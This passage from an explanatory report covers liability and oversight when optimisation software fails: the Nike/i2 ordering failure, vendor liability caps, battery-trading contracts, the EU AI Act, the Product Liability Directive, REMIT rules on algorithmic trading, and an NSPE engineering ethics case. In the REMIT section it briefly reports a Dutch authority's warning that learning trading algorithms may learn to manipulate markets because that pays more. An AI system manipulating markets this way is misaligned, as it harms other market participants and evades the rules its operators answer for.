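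NERC's firmer steps in 2026 concern the electricity that data centres use. Its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out "essential actions" for grid companies that deal with these large loads. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal on these loads in November. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes a voluntary guideline that also addresses equipment manufacturers, which NERC's binding standards don't cover. NERC could address vendors of control-room AI in the same way.

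Schlottmann says AI doesn't change the basic obligations of the companies that NERC regulates. For now, when a utility adopts such a tool, certified operators still make the decisions, and the utility is responsible for their training and tools.

The rule on alarm monitors may not be enough, because it covers alarm processing that stops, whereas an AI tool could keep running and leave out the one alarm that matters. Similarly, MISO's computers in 2003 received the signal that FirstEnergy's first line had disconnected, but displayed it as a switch operation that staff had to look up, and staff didn't discover the loss until that evening. Before relying on an AI tool to summarise alarms, a utility could test it on records of past disturbances, with one important failure among hundreds of routine messages, and count how often the summary omits that failure.

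## Nike, i2 and the contracts between vendors and customers

Planning software contributed to Nike ordering the wrong shoes in 2000, but nobody published a detailed account of how it failed, like the one investigators of the 2003 blackout published about FirstEnergy's alarms. The evidence comes from company filings, shareholder lawsuits and press interviews, and most of the people who spoke had a reason to blame someone else.

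### How Nike's software placed its orders

Retailers ordered most Nike shoes six months ahead, but the manufacturing cycle took nine months, so Nike had to order some shoes before it had firm orders from retailers. It bought two programs from i2 Technologies, a Dallas software company. One forecast demand, and the other planned which shoes the factories would make.

Nike connected i2's programs to its old systems instead of waiting for a new company-wide order system from the software company SAP. The programs went live in June 2000. *Nike Rebounds*, a 2004 article in CIO magazine that drew partly on shareholders' court filings, describes the problems that followed. The two programs used different business rules and data formats. Recording a single entry could take a minute. The system often crashed because Nike had tens of millions of product numbers, and it ignored some orders and duplicated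 others.

The demand planner also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make and could have placed more duplicate orders. In the Alibaba example, a warehouse with a target of 300 units and 300 on the way orders nothing. If the record of those 300 disappears, it orders another 300 under the same rule. Nike hasn't published its ordering rule, but any rule that subtracts earlier orders has this weakness.

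### The wrong shoes and the missing profit

*In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002), a federal judge's opinion, summarises the allegations of shareholders who sued Nike. They alleged that Nike sent Asian factories double orders for millions of unpopular shoes, such as the Air Garnett II, and ordered too few popular ones, such as the Air Force One. They also alleged that Nike accepted up to $90 million worth of slow sellers, was $80–100 million short of shoes in strong demand, and spent an extra $3.25 to $7.25 a pair flying shoes in to make up for delays. *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, in the Los Angeles Times, adds that Nike made five million pairs of spring styles for which it had no orders.

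At that stage of the case, the judge had to treat the allegations as true, so his opinion doesn't prove them. But Nike confirmed the outline. In its *Form 8-K* (2001), dated 26 February, Nike cut its profit forecast for the quarter from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. It partly blamed "complications" with its new planning systems, without naming i2. Its finance chief told analysts that day that "initially the software did not perform as we expected". According to eWeek, the chairman, Phil Knight, asked, "This is what we get for our $400 million?" That was roughly the budget for Nike's whole supply-chain project. Nike later put i2's part at $10 million, though some observers thought it was more.

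It is hard to tell how much of the profit shortfall was due to the software. Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001) reports that US footwear revenue fell by 15% from a year earlier and net income by 33%, to $97 million. It also cites weak demand for mid-priced shoes and a weak euro as causes. Profit was about $48 million below the middle of the earlier forecast. At the previous year's gross margin, losing $80–100 million in sales would have cost $21–27 million after tax, about half of the shortfall. Discounts on surplus shoes and air freight would account for some of the rest.

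Nike's shares fell by about a fifth. *Cauley Geller Bowman Coates LLP Announces Class Action Lawsuit Against i2 Technologies* (2001) reports that i2's shares fell 22% in a day, to $27.56. Shareholders sued both companies. Nike's shareholders complained that in December 2000 the company had predicted healthy growth, a month after hiring consultants to bypass parts of the i2 system. King dismissed their suit, with permission to try again, because they had shown that the project's managers knew of the problems but not that the executives they were suing did. The SEC, the US securities regulator, puts the settlement fund in the i2 shareholders' case at about $85 million. But i2 had other legal troubles by then, including charges from the SEC, so that sum doesn't measure the harm from the Nike project.

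### Nike's account and i2's reply

Bill Beecher, i2's finance chief, told CFO magazine that he didn't want to claim i2 was "100 percent responsible". He said Nike had chosen not to use i2's template for the apparel industry, and that the customised installation had strained the software. He conceded that i2 could have directed the project more forcefully. Other i2 officials blamed the links to suppliers' and customers' systems more than the software.

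Customisation doesn't clear i2 of responsibility, because the programs needed heavy customisation to work with Nike's old systems at all. A former i2 employee, by then an industry analyst, said that the software couldn't do everything Nike wanted, and i2's consultants on the project could have objected. But Nike chose to install the programs before its SAP system was ready, while its technology staff were also working on two other large projects. Its chief information officer later told CIO magazine, "You can never train enough," when discussing the planners' preparation, and said that Nike could probably have taken more time.

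Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* gives a simpler cause for some of the duplicates, which is that Nike placed some orders in both the old and the new systems. Fault could therefore lie at six points:

| Point of failure | Evidence at Nike | Who could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | No published comparison of forecasts with sales | i2 |
| Data | Analysts called Nike's data inadequate for the forecasts it wanted | Nike |
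| Configuration | No apparel template; reportedly too much detail, too far ahead | Nike's managers and i2's consultants |
| Integration | i2's two programs didn't fit together; some orders entered twice | i2 for its own programs, both companies for the links to old systems |
| Training | Nike admitted that planners were poorly prepared | Nike, with i2's help |
| Decision to act | Factories received the duplicate orders | Nike |

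The most specific evidence in the Nike and i2 case concerns lost and duplicated orders, which a perfect forecast wouldn't have prevented, though people often describe the case as a failure of the forecasting algorithm.

The decision to act on the software's output has received the least attention. Nike had about 200 planners and, by 2004, 120,000 products, or about 600 per planner, so the planners couldn't have checked everything. But if the double orders really ran to millions of shoes, checking the largest orders would probably have caught some of the duplicates. The managers who let a new system send orders to factories without such a check bear more responsibility than any one planner.

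The Los Angeles Times reported in April 2001 that neither company would specify what had gone wrong. Nike and i2 didn't publish their contract, their test results or a breakdown of the loss by cause, and the shareholders' cases were about what executives had told investors. It is unclear whether planners approved the duplicate orders or the system sent them automatically.

That spring, Nike moved its short- and medium-term shoe planning to SAP but kept i2's demand planner for clothing, so it evidently still saw some value in the program. Nike told CIO that it now trusted the computer more for reliable sellers and its planners more for new or volatile products. The American car-parts chain's experiment later found much the same division between old and new parts.

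### Terms that leave most of the loss with the customer

If Nike had sued i2, the outcome would have depended largely on their contract. Standard terms for business software, including programs that plan stock or energy use, usually contain some version of these clauses:

| Clause | What it usually says | Effect on a bad recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer | The software will work broadly as documented, but the vendor doesn't promise accurate forecasts or savings | A wrong forecast is not in itself a breach |
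| Duty to check | The customer reviews outputs and is responsible for decisions based on them | The vendor can blame the customer for acting on an obvious error |
| Excluded losses | The vendor doesn't pay for lost profit or indirect loss | Most of the harm from empty shelves falls outside the contract |
| Liability cap | Compensation can't exceed a set sum, often a year's fees | Compensation depends on the price of the software, not the value of the goods |

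Large customers can negotiate better terms, and contracts often make exceptions for fraud or personal injury. When software controls equipment, there is also the question of who keeps the plant within its operating limits. A vendor will usually want to leave that to the customer.

Suppose a retailer pays €400,000 a year for ordering software. A faulty update doubles its orders for a week, which uses up the budget for other products and costs €10 million:

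| Loss | Amount | Left after excluding lost profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit on sales the retailer couldn't make | €6 million | €0 |
| Surplus stock sold below cost | €3 million | €3 million |
| Storage and extra freight | €1 million | €1 million |
| Total | €10 million | €4 million |

A cap of one year's fees then reduces the €4 million to €400,000, or 4% of the loss. If the vendor can show that the retailer should have noticed the doubled orders, the retailer may get even less.

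The duty to check is reasonable for a few large orders, but much less so when the vendor has sold the software as a way to avoid checking. At Alibaba's scale of 140,000 or more decisions a day, a clause imposing that duty would require work that nobody intends to do. A fairer clause would specify checks that people can carry out, such as reviewing the 50 largest orders and any that exceed twice the usual quantity.

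Vendors have a good argument for caps. A vendor with 100 customers like this retailer earns €40 million a year, but if the same update reached them all, the customers' losses could come to €1 billion. The vendor couldn't pay that, and insuring against it would raise every customer's fees.

However, a low cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent the fault. If the update has a 1% chance of going wrong, the retailer's expected loss is €100,000 and the vendor's expected payout is €4,000. A €20,000 test that halved the risk would save €50,000 on average, but only €2,000 of that would go to the vendor. The vendor has more reason to test if one test covers 100 customers, or if a fault would damage its reputation, as i2's share price showed. A higher, insured cap for duplicated orders and lost data would also strengthen the incentive, because the vendor controls those faults far better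 than it controls demand.

### When a cap fails

Courts don't always enforce these terms, because a British law lets them reject unreasonable ones. In 1996, the English Court of Appeal refused to apply a £100,000 liability cap in a contract between St Albans council and the computer company ICL, and the council recovered several times that sum. ICL's software had overcounted the area's population, which led the council to set a local tax too low.

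Another i2 customer, the US department-store chain Dillard's, took the company to trial. Dillard's had paid about $8 million for a licence, according to Chain Store Age's *Dillards wins licensing lawsuit against i2 Technologies* (2010). It claimed that two planning programs lacked essential functions and that i2 had knowingly misrepresented what they could do. A Texas jury found fraud and breach of warranty. According to Susman Godfrey (2010), the law firm that represented Dillard's, the award included more than $76 million for lost profits and $150 million in punitive damages.

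The contract limited i2's liability, but the limit didn't protect the company against a finding of fraud, as a lawyer explains in OpenView's *How to Get Sued over your EULA, and Lose!* (2010). JDA Software (2011), which had bought i2 five months before the verdict, reports that the court entered a judgment of $237 million and that the parties settled for $57 million during the appeal. The settlement was about seven times the licence fee.

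JDA called the verdict "inexplicable". According to Benzinga's *JDA Software To Challenge Dillard's Verdict (JDAS)*, the company pointed out that Dillard's had formally accepted both programs and used them for years, and that the jury had also found that i2 complied with both contracts. The case therefore offers little help to a customer whose software simply forecast badly. Dillard's won so much because the jury believed i2 had lied about its product, and a customer who can't prove that will usually recover no more than the cap allows.

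### Firms that trade a battery for its owner

Battery owners often hire a specialist firm, called a battery optimiser, to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The firm's software usually controls the battery directly, so the owner has no recommendation to check. The contract divides the battery's earnings between the owner and the firm in one of three main ways.

With revenue sharing, the firm keeps a percentage. With a guaranteed minimum, or floor, it makes up the difference if the owner's income falls below an agreed sum, and usually takes a larger share of anything above it. With a fixed-fee contract, often called a toll, the firm pays the owner a set amount to use the battery and keeps whatever it earns. Suppose a battery earns £5 million in a good year and £2 million in a bad one. With invented but plausible terms, the results in millions of pounds are:

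| Contract | Owner, good year | Firm, good year | Owner, bad year | Firm, bad year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm keeps 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| £3m minimum, firm keeps 25% above it | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Fixed fee of £3.4m | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

If the firm makes a bad trade that costs £400,000 in a good year, the owner bears £360,000 of the loss under revenue sharing, £300,000 under the guaranteed minimum and nothing under the fixed fee. In a bad year, the firm bears the whole loss under the guaranteed minimum, as it does under the fixed fee. The owner and the firm split the loss by the same rules when a British control room passes over the battery, even though neither of them made that decision.

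A guarantee protects a battery's owner only if the firm can pay it. When price differences shrink, they shrink for every battery the firm has guaranteed, so the firm may run short of money just when the owners need their minimum payments. The owner also usually bears the loss if the battery breaks down, since most firms won't pay in full for a battery they can't use.

Wear creates a different conflict, because each cycle (one full charge and discharge) shortens the battery's life. An extra cycle that earns £1,500 but causes £2,000 of wear isn't worth running, yet a firm that keeps 10% of revenue gains £150 from it while the owner loses £650. If the firm instead pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps all the revenue, it gains £1,500 from the cycle and the owner loses £2,000. The fixed fee best protects the owner from bad trades, but it also gives the firm the strongest reason to overwork the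 battery.

Owners deal with this by limiting the number of cycles per day or year, often to match the manufacturer's warranty, which excessive cycling can void. They can also charge the firm for wear. With a fixed fee, the right charge in this example is £2,000 a cycle, so that the firm runs an extra cycle only if that cycle earns more than £2,000. With 10% revenue sharing, the right charge is £200, because the firm receives only a tenth of the earnings. A charge of £2,000 would stop it from running any extra cycle that earned less than £20,000.

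If the firm breaks the cycle limit and ruins the battery, a liability cap of one year's fees, £500,000 in the first contract, might cover only a fraction of the cost of replacement cells. An owner should try to exclude this damage from the cap and program the limit into the battery's own controls, much as Google's local system checks each cooling action.

Battery firms can accept more risk than planning vendors, partly because they make the decisions themselves and because meters and market records show what the battery earned. A retailer's profit depends on its buyers, promotions and suppliers as well as the software. A planning vendor could still be paid a share of the savings if the customer tested the software in randomly chosen shops, as the car-parts chain did. But the vendor would then have a financial reason to discourage even good overrides.

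### Should the vendor share responsibility for the algorithm?

Lokad, a French vendor of supply-chain planning software, thinks that vendors and customers should share responsibility. Its founder, Joannes Vermorel, made this argument in a company broadcast in January 2026. Lokad is responsible for the integrity of its system. A named employee, the supply chain scientist, is personally responsible for the "numerical recipe" that turns a client's data into decisions. The client has to pass on business knowledge that Lokad can't be expected to have, such as a new regulation in one Canadian province.

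Planners with such knowledge should get the recipe changed, ideally within an hour, instead of correcting thousands of forecasts that the software will replace the following week. Vermorel says that about one in ten of these changes improves the recipe permanently, though this figure comes from Lokad's own experience.

He compares this to the arrival of business computers in the 1960s, when accountants stopped answering for arithmetic because they could blame IBM if the machine got it wrong. The comparison partly holds. A vendor can promise that its software won't duplicate orders or lose records, and such errors were reportedly much of what went wrong at Nike. But no vendor can promise that the Air Garnetts will sell, because demand, unlike arithmetic, has no right answer in advance. A named scientist also makes it easier to get an explanation, but the contract still determines whether the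 client gets any money.

Lokad has a commercial interest in this argument. Its service comes with a scientist for each client, and Vermorel mainly criticises rivals that charge per user and so, he says, profit from endless manual corrections. He tells listeners to assume that he is "maximally biased". His claim that every override of a forecast harms the company is too strong. Buyers' vetoes lowered profit on average in the 2020 car-parts study, but merchants' changes to the forecast raised profit in the 2025 study of a spare-parts chain.

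There are also good reasons to leave responsibility with the customer. The customer chooses the objective, keeps the profit when the software does well, and can stop an order that looks wrong. If it could pass its losses to the vendor, it would have less reason to check the software's advice. A vendor that had to pay for those losses might also recommend whatever was easiest to defend. Leftover stock is easier to count than missed sales, so a vendor liable for leftovers might recommend 100 units in the newsvendor example when the best order was 109.

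These are strong arguments for making the customer bear ordinary forecasting errors, but they are much weaker for a fault the customer could not see, such as a change hidden in an update, because only the vendor could have tested for it. Dividing responsibility this way requires a lasting record of every order and every change to the recipe. If Nike's system really deleted order data after six to eight weeks, its records may have been little help by February 2001, when the two companies began blaming each other in public.

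## What European law asks of vendors and operators

A vendor and its customer can agree in a contract how to share a loss, but the contract can't remove their legal duties. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties before any harm occurs, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation afterwards. In wholesale energy markets, the REMIT regulation also makes companies responsible for software that trades on their behalf. The strictest part of the AI Act doesn't cover most industrial optimisers, because companies use them to save money rather than to prevent harm.

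### Provider, deployer and the person at the screen

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a company buys an optimiser, the vendor is normally the provider and the customer the deployer. A company that builds software for its own use is both. The operator at the screen is usually an employee of the deployer, so the Act puts no duties on that person directly.

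Two articles deal with human oversight. Article 14 covers the design of the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it:

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Let overseers see the system's limits, notice faults and interpret its output correctly | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Automation bias | Help overseers stay aware of it | Give overseers the support they need |
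| Power to intervene | Let overseers disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system | Give overseers the authority to do so |
| Daily use | Specify any oversight measures that the deployer has to take | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months |

The vendor's work is of little use without the operating company's, and vice versa. A stop button doesn't help an engineer who needs a manager's permission to press it, and an engineer who is free to overrule the software has little basis for doing so if it shows only a number. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

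The Act doesn't set a maximum workload. If a company gave a trained planner far too many recommendations to check, a regulator could reasonably argue that this isn't effective oversight, but would have to rely on general wording. Article 14 also mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a system could comply even if its operators routinely ignored good advice.

### Why most optimisers aren't high-risk

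A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list in the Act. The list includes acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. It does not include ordering stock, so the systems at Alibaba and Zara would fall outside it regardless of how much money is at stake.

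Grid and data-centre software is closer to the line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that infrastructure software should count as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. This excludes systems that are merely "optimisation-oriented", meaning that they improve efficiency or cost. The draft gives examples on both sides:

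| Sector | Outside | Inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid, while other systems handle safety | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown |
| Road traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights |
| Digital infrastructure | Predicting the load on a network | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre |

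By this test, Google's cooling software would probably fall outside, since it aims to save energy and a separate local system checks every action. TenneT's GridOptions is harder to classify because it helps operators prevent overloads, which sounds protective, but only advises them.

The draft is inconsistent about whether advice counts. The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a vendor can't avoid the list just by adding an approval button. Yet the draft places some anomaly detection for electricity grids outside the list, on the grounds that a human operator checks the results and the software only informs the operator's decision. This software is hard to distinguish from the anomaly detection in the table, which also supports decisions.

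The draft also gives software that warns a control room of a coming outage as an example of an excluded system, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But a missing warning can let an outage spread, as happened in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarms stayed silent. The draft's better reason is that the software is only one precaution among several, though this depends on the other precautions working.

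### Backups and critical entities

Under the draft guidelines, companies should consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. An optimiser that suggests a dangerous setting matters much less if a separate device will block that setting.

But the backup has to be independent. Suppose an optimiser produces a dangerous setting once in ten years, and a cut-off fails to stop it one time in 1,000. Harm then occurs about once in 10,000 years. But if a tenth of the dangerous settings come from a faulty sensor that also gives the cut-off wrong readings, harm occurs about once in 100 years. FirstEnergy's backup server wasn't independent in this sense. Anyone who relies on a backup to keep an optimiser out of the high-risk category should have to show what the two share.

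Under the draft, infrastructure software is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same system is not high-risk when a company without that status uses it, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

This sensibly concentrates on the largest risks, but it is awkward for vendors, who may not know which customers are critical entities. The European Commission replies that a customer can use its purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing its status. A vendor that sells to many utilities may find it simplest to build one compliant version.

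A customer can also turn an ordinary optimiser into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. If a utility starts to rely on a demand forecaster to protect its lines from overload, the utility can become the new provider under the Act. The vendor must then cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the vendor had clearly specified that customers must not convert its software to high-risk use, so vendors have an obvious reason to include that restriction in every manual.

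Software that evaluates operators may face stricter rules than the optimiser they use. The Act's list also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A retailer's stock optimiser is not on the list, but an AI tool that scored each buyer's overrides for an annual review could well be covered.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) recorded a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list, including those in critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for safety components of regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

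The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which covered quality management, and were still developing the rest.

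The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify.

However, software whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if the vendor sells it only to save fuel. It is high-risk only if it is also part of a listed product or kind of infrastructure. Suppose an optimiser lowers the fuel bill of a steam plant by changing the pressure. If an independent valve reliably releases excess pressure, a wrong setting wastes fuel, and the optimiser is probably not a safety component. Without such a valve, the same error could burst a pipe, and the optimiser should count as one.

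The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May, before the EU adopted these amendments. The consultation closed on 23 June, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. In the final text, the Commission will need to reconcile the draft's emphasis on direct protection with the exception for dangerous failures. For example, the draft excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, much as part of Swissgrid's Optimizer does. (Switzerland isn't in the EU, so the comparison is only technical.) The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but leaves the tool out because the link to harm is indirect. A critic could now argue that a failure with those effects endangers people.

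A vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the new date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The design-change rule suits a lift better than software that retrains every night, because the software's behaviour can change a great deal while its design stays the same. The amendments don't specify how much retraining counts as a change of design.

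European law now treats machinery separately. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including an exempt stock optimiser, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amendments weakened this duty too, and companies don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

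### An injured worker and a factory's lost production

The AI Act lets regulators punish a company, but it doesn't compensate accident victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets them claim compensation, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May. Software already on the market before that date stays under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

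Only damage suffered by a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, can give rise to a claim. The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally.

Suppose a vendor's faulty update makes an optimiser set the steam pressure in a factory too high. A pipe bursts, burns a worker and stops production for two weeks. If the worker can prove the defect and its connection to the accident, the result is:

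| Loss | Amount | Can the victim claim from the vendor under the directive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker's medical costs and lost wages | €80,000 | Yes |
| Worker's pain and distress | €40,000 | As far as national law allows |
| Worker's own phone, also used at home | €800 | Yes |
| Factory's pipework | €200,000 | No |
| Factory's lost production | €2,000,000 | No |

The directive covers at most about 5% of the total. The factory fails both tests, because it is a company and its losses aren't on the list. It can still sue under its contract or national negligence law, but a liability cap may leave it with very little. An insurer that has compensated the worker may be able to take over the worker's claim, but the factory has no claim under the directive for its own insurer to take over.

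The directive doesn't cover pure financial loss, meaning loss without any injury or damage to property. If a faulty update doubles a shop's orders, the owner has no claim under the directive, even as a self-employed person. But the directive does cover financial loss that results from an injury. A self-employed baker burned by a defective oven controller can claim for income lost while recovering, though not for damage to an oven used only for work.

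Under the directive, a vendor can't use the kind of liability cap found in a typical software contract against an injured worker, or reduce the worker's compensation because someone else was also at fault. If a colleague in the control room approved the wrong pressure, the vendor still owes the worker full compensation, though national law may let it recover a share from the employer.

If the injured person is the operator who mistakenly approved the setting, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. It would have to consider what the operator could see and how much time there was to check. The vendor might also argue that its advice isn't defective because the manual tells people to verify it. But under the directive, defectiveness depends on reasonably foreseeable use as well as instructions, and a vendor that knows operators approve hundreds of recommendations a day can easily foresee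 that they won't check them all.

Software defects can be very hard to prove. Even GE's engineers struggled to find the fault in their own alarm system, and an injured worker would be very unlikely to manage that alone. The European Union therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The vendor can try to rebut that presumption.

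Software is also presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the vendor rebuts the presumption. If a high-risk optimiser breaches the AI Act's safety requirements, an injured worker may therefore be able to use the breach to establish that the software was defective. If the optimiser is exempt from those requirements, the worker has to establish the defect another way.

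The directive also partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap. A vendor can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy, and courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A vendor can't avoid liability merely because the defect arrived in a later update under its control. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. A worker injured by behaviour that nobody could have discovered might therefore get nothing from the vendor.

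### When software trades energy

In wholesale energy markets, EU law makes the trading company responsible for its software, even if someone else wrote it. REMIT, the regulation against manipulation in these markets, has included an article on algorithmic trading (Article 5a) since May 2024. The article applies when an algorithm decides details such as an order's price, quantity or timing with little or no human intervention.

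A company that trades in this way must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. It must test and monitor its systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and prepare for a breakdown. It must also keep records for five years, compared with a minimum of six months under the AI Act.

ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) puts trading algorithms from outside vendors within REMIT's rules, however simple they are. It leaves out signal generators, which suggest a trade for a human trader to check and carry out. REMIT therefore roughly separates advisory mode from direct control, whereas the Commission's draft guidelines reject human involvement as a test. That makes REMIT easier to apply, but a trader who approves every suggestion within a second is still formally deciding, and a company might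 keep such a trader partly to stay outside the rules.

Willis and Parker, in *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, doubt that the regulation covers all vendor algorithms, and think each needs its own assessment. In one of their examples, one company runs a battery with an algorithm that decides when to charge and discharge, while another company places the orders. The company that places the orders answers to the regulator, even if the first company wrote the algorithm. A battery owner who hires a specialist firm should therefore check which company places the orders.

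A trading company that buys its software needs the vendor's help to comply. Willis and Parker recommend contract terms on testing, record keeping, monitoring and assistance with the company's legal duties. A small trader may not get these terms from a vendor that uses a standard contract, but it remains responsible to the regulator. That gives it a good reason to choose a different vendor, which is probably a benefit of the rule.

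Some controls don't require the trader to understand the algorithm. A company with a single 50-megawatt battery could block any order above 50 megawatts, whether a programming error, bad data or a tired employee had caused it. The power exchange Nord Pool also recommends in its guidance having a way to shut the algorithm off immediately.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. Energy regulators generally hold that a company can break the rules without intending to. The Dutch competition authority has warned that learning algorithms may come to manipulate a market because it is more profitable than trading honestly. A company that rewards its software only for profit could then be penalised for a strategy that nobody chose. As of 2024, the known penalties for erroneous orders appeared to involve human traders rather than algorithms, so it was unclear how strictly regulators would apply the rules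 to software.

### Should optimisers be exempt?

The case for exempting optimisers from the high-risk rules is strongest in retail. If a stock optimiser orders too many coats, the retailer loses money, and it could have negotiated better terms or tested the software first. A safety assessment would add cost without protecting anyone's health. The European Union also argues that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were missing and national authorities were slow to start work.

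It also makes engineering sense to put the strictest rules on the device that disconnects an overloaded line, because it protects people from both a bad recommendation and a tired engineer's mistake. Strict rules for the optimiser could even make a grid less safe if they discouraged utilities from adopting tools like GridOptions and left operators with the few switching plans they already know.

The companies that choose grid software don't bear most of the cost when it fails. The 2003 blackout cost the United States at least $4 billion. If an optimiser saves a utility $1 million a year but adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a blackout on that scale, the expected cost to society is $4 million a year. The utility would pay only a small part of that, so buying the software might still make sense for the utility.

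An exemption based on purpose also gives the vendor a reason to describe its product as an efficiency tool. The exception for dangerous failures limits this, but before an accident the vendor will often be the one who works out what happens when the software fails. If a grid optimiser is outside the high-risk category, the AI Act also doesn't require its user to keep logs or appoint competent overseers with authority, though these duties are a small burden compared with a full assessment.

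The exemption therefore seems right for stock ordering and for most cooling systems with independent limits. Applying either all the requirements or none is a poor choice for software that helps run a power grid. The EU could exempt such software from the full assessment but still require critical entities to give the people who oversee it training and authority, keep its logs and test whether the backup works when the optimiser fails. Utilities can already demand most of this when they buy the software.

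## The duties of engineers and plant owners

The EU's AI Act places the duty of human oversight on companies. In the United States, engineering law also places duties on individuals. A licensed professional engineer who seals a set of plans takes responsibility for their accuracy and completeness, and can lose the licence for approving bad work. Licensing boards and professional societies now apply these duties to work produced with AI. But those bodies had documents such as plans and reports in mind, and many engineers in American industry don't need a licence.

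### An engineer who checked the report but not the design

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a board that rules on ethics cases. One of its cases, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a contaminant and a design for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had strong technical skills but little confidence as a writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A therefore had AI software draft the report, and used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool for the plans.

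| | Report | Design documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer A's check | Compared key facts with journal articles and searched for copied phrases | Looked over the plans quickly and adjusted a few elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | A very polished introduction; minor edits needed elsewhere | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required |
| The board's conclusion | Partly ethical | Use of the tool acceptable, but failure to control it and its output unethical |

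The report was only partly ethical because Engineer A had uploaded the client's data without permission, which the board considered equivalent to publishing the data. The report also lacked technical citations.

The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, but advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. This is not entirely consistent with an earlier part of the same opinion, where the board wrote that AI had shaped both documents so much that the rule on crediting other people's work warranted disclosure.

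### Responsible charge in a control room

The design failed the test of "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings afterwards without having been involved in the design is not enough.

Taken literally, this would rule out any design that AI produced alone, however carefully an engineer checked it. But the board accepted that Engineer A had control over the report, even though AI had written the first draft, because the engineer had checked it thoroughly. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the task, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it.

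Engineer A could have spent another day on the plans, but an operator who receives a recommendation every five minutes, as Google's cooling engineers did, has no time to check each one thoroughly. The operator usually had no part in choosing the objective or the operating limits either. Approving recommendations this way is therefore close to reviewing finished work without having helped to produce it, which the definition rules out.

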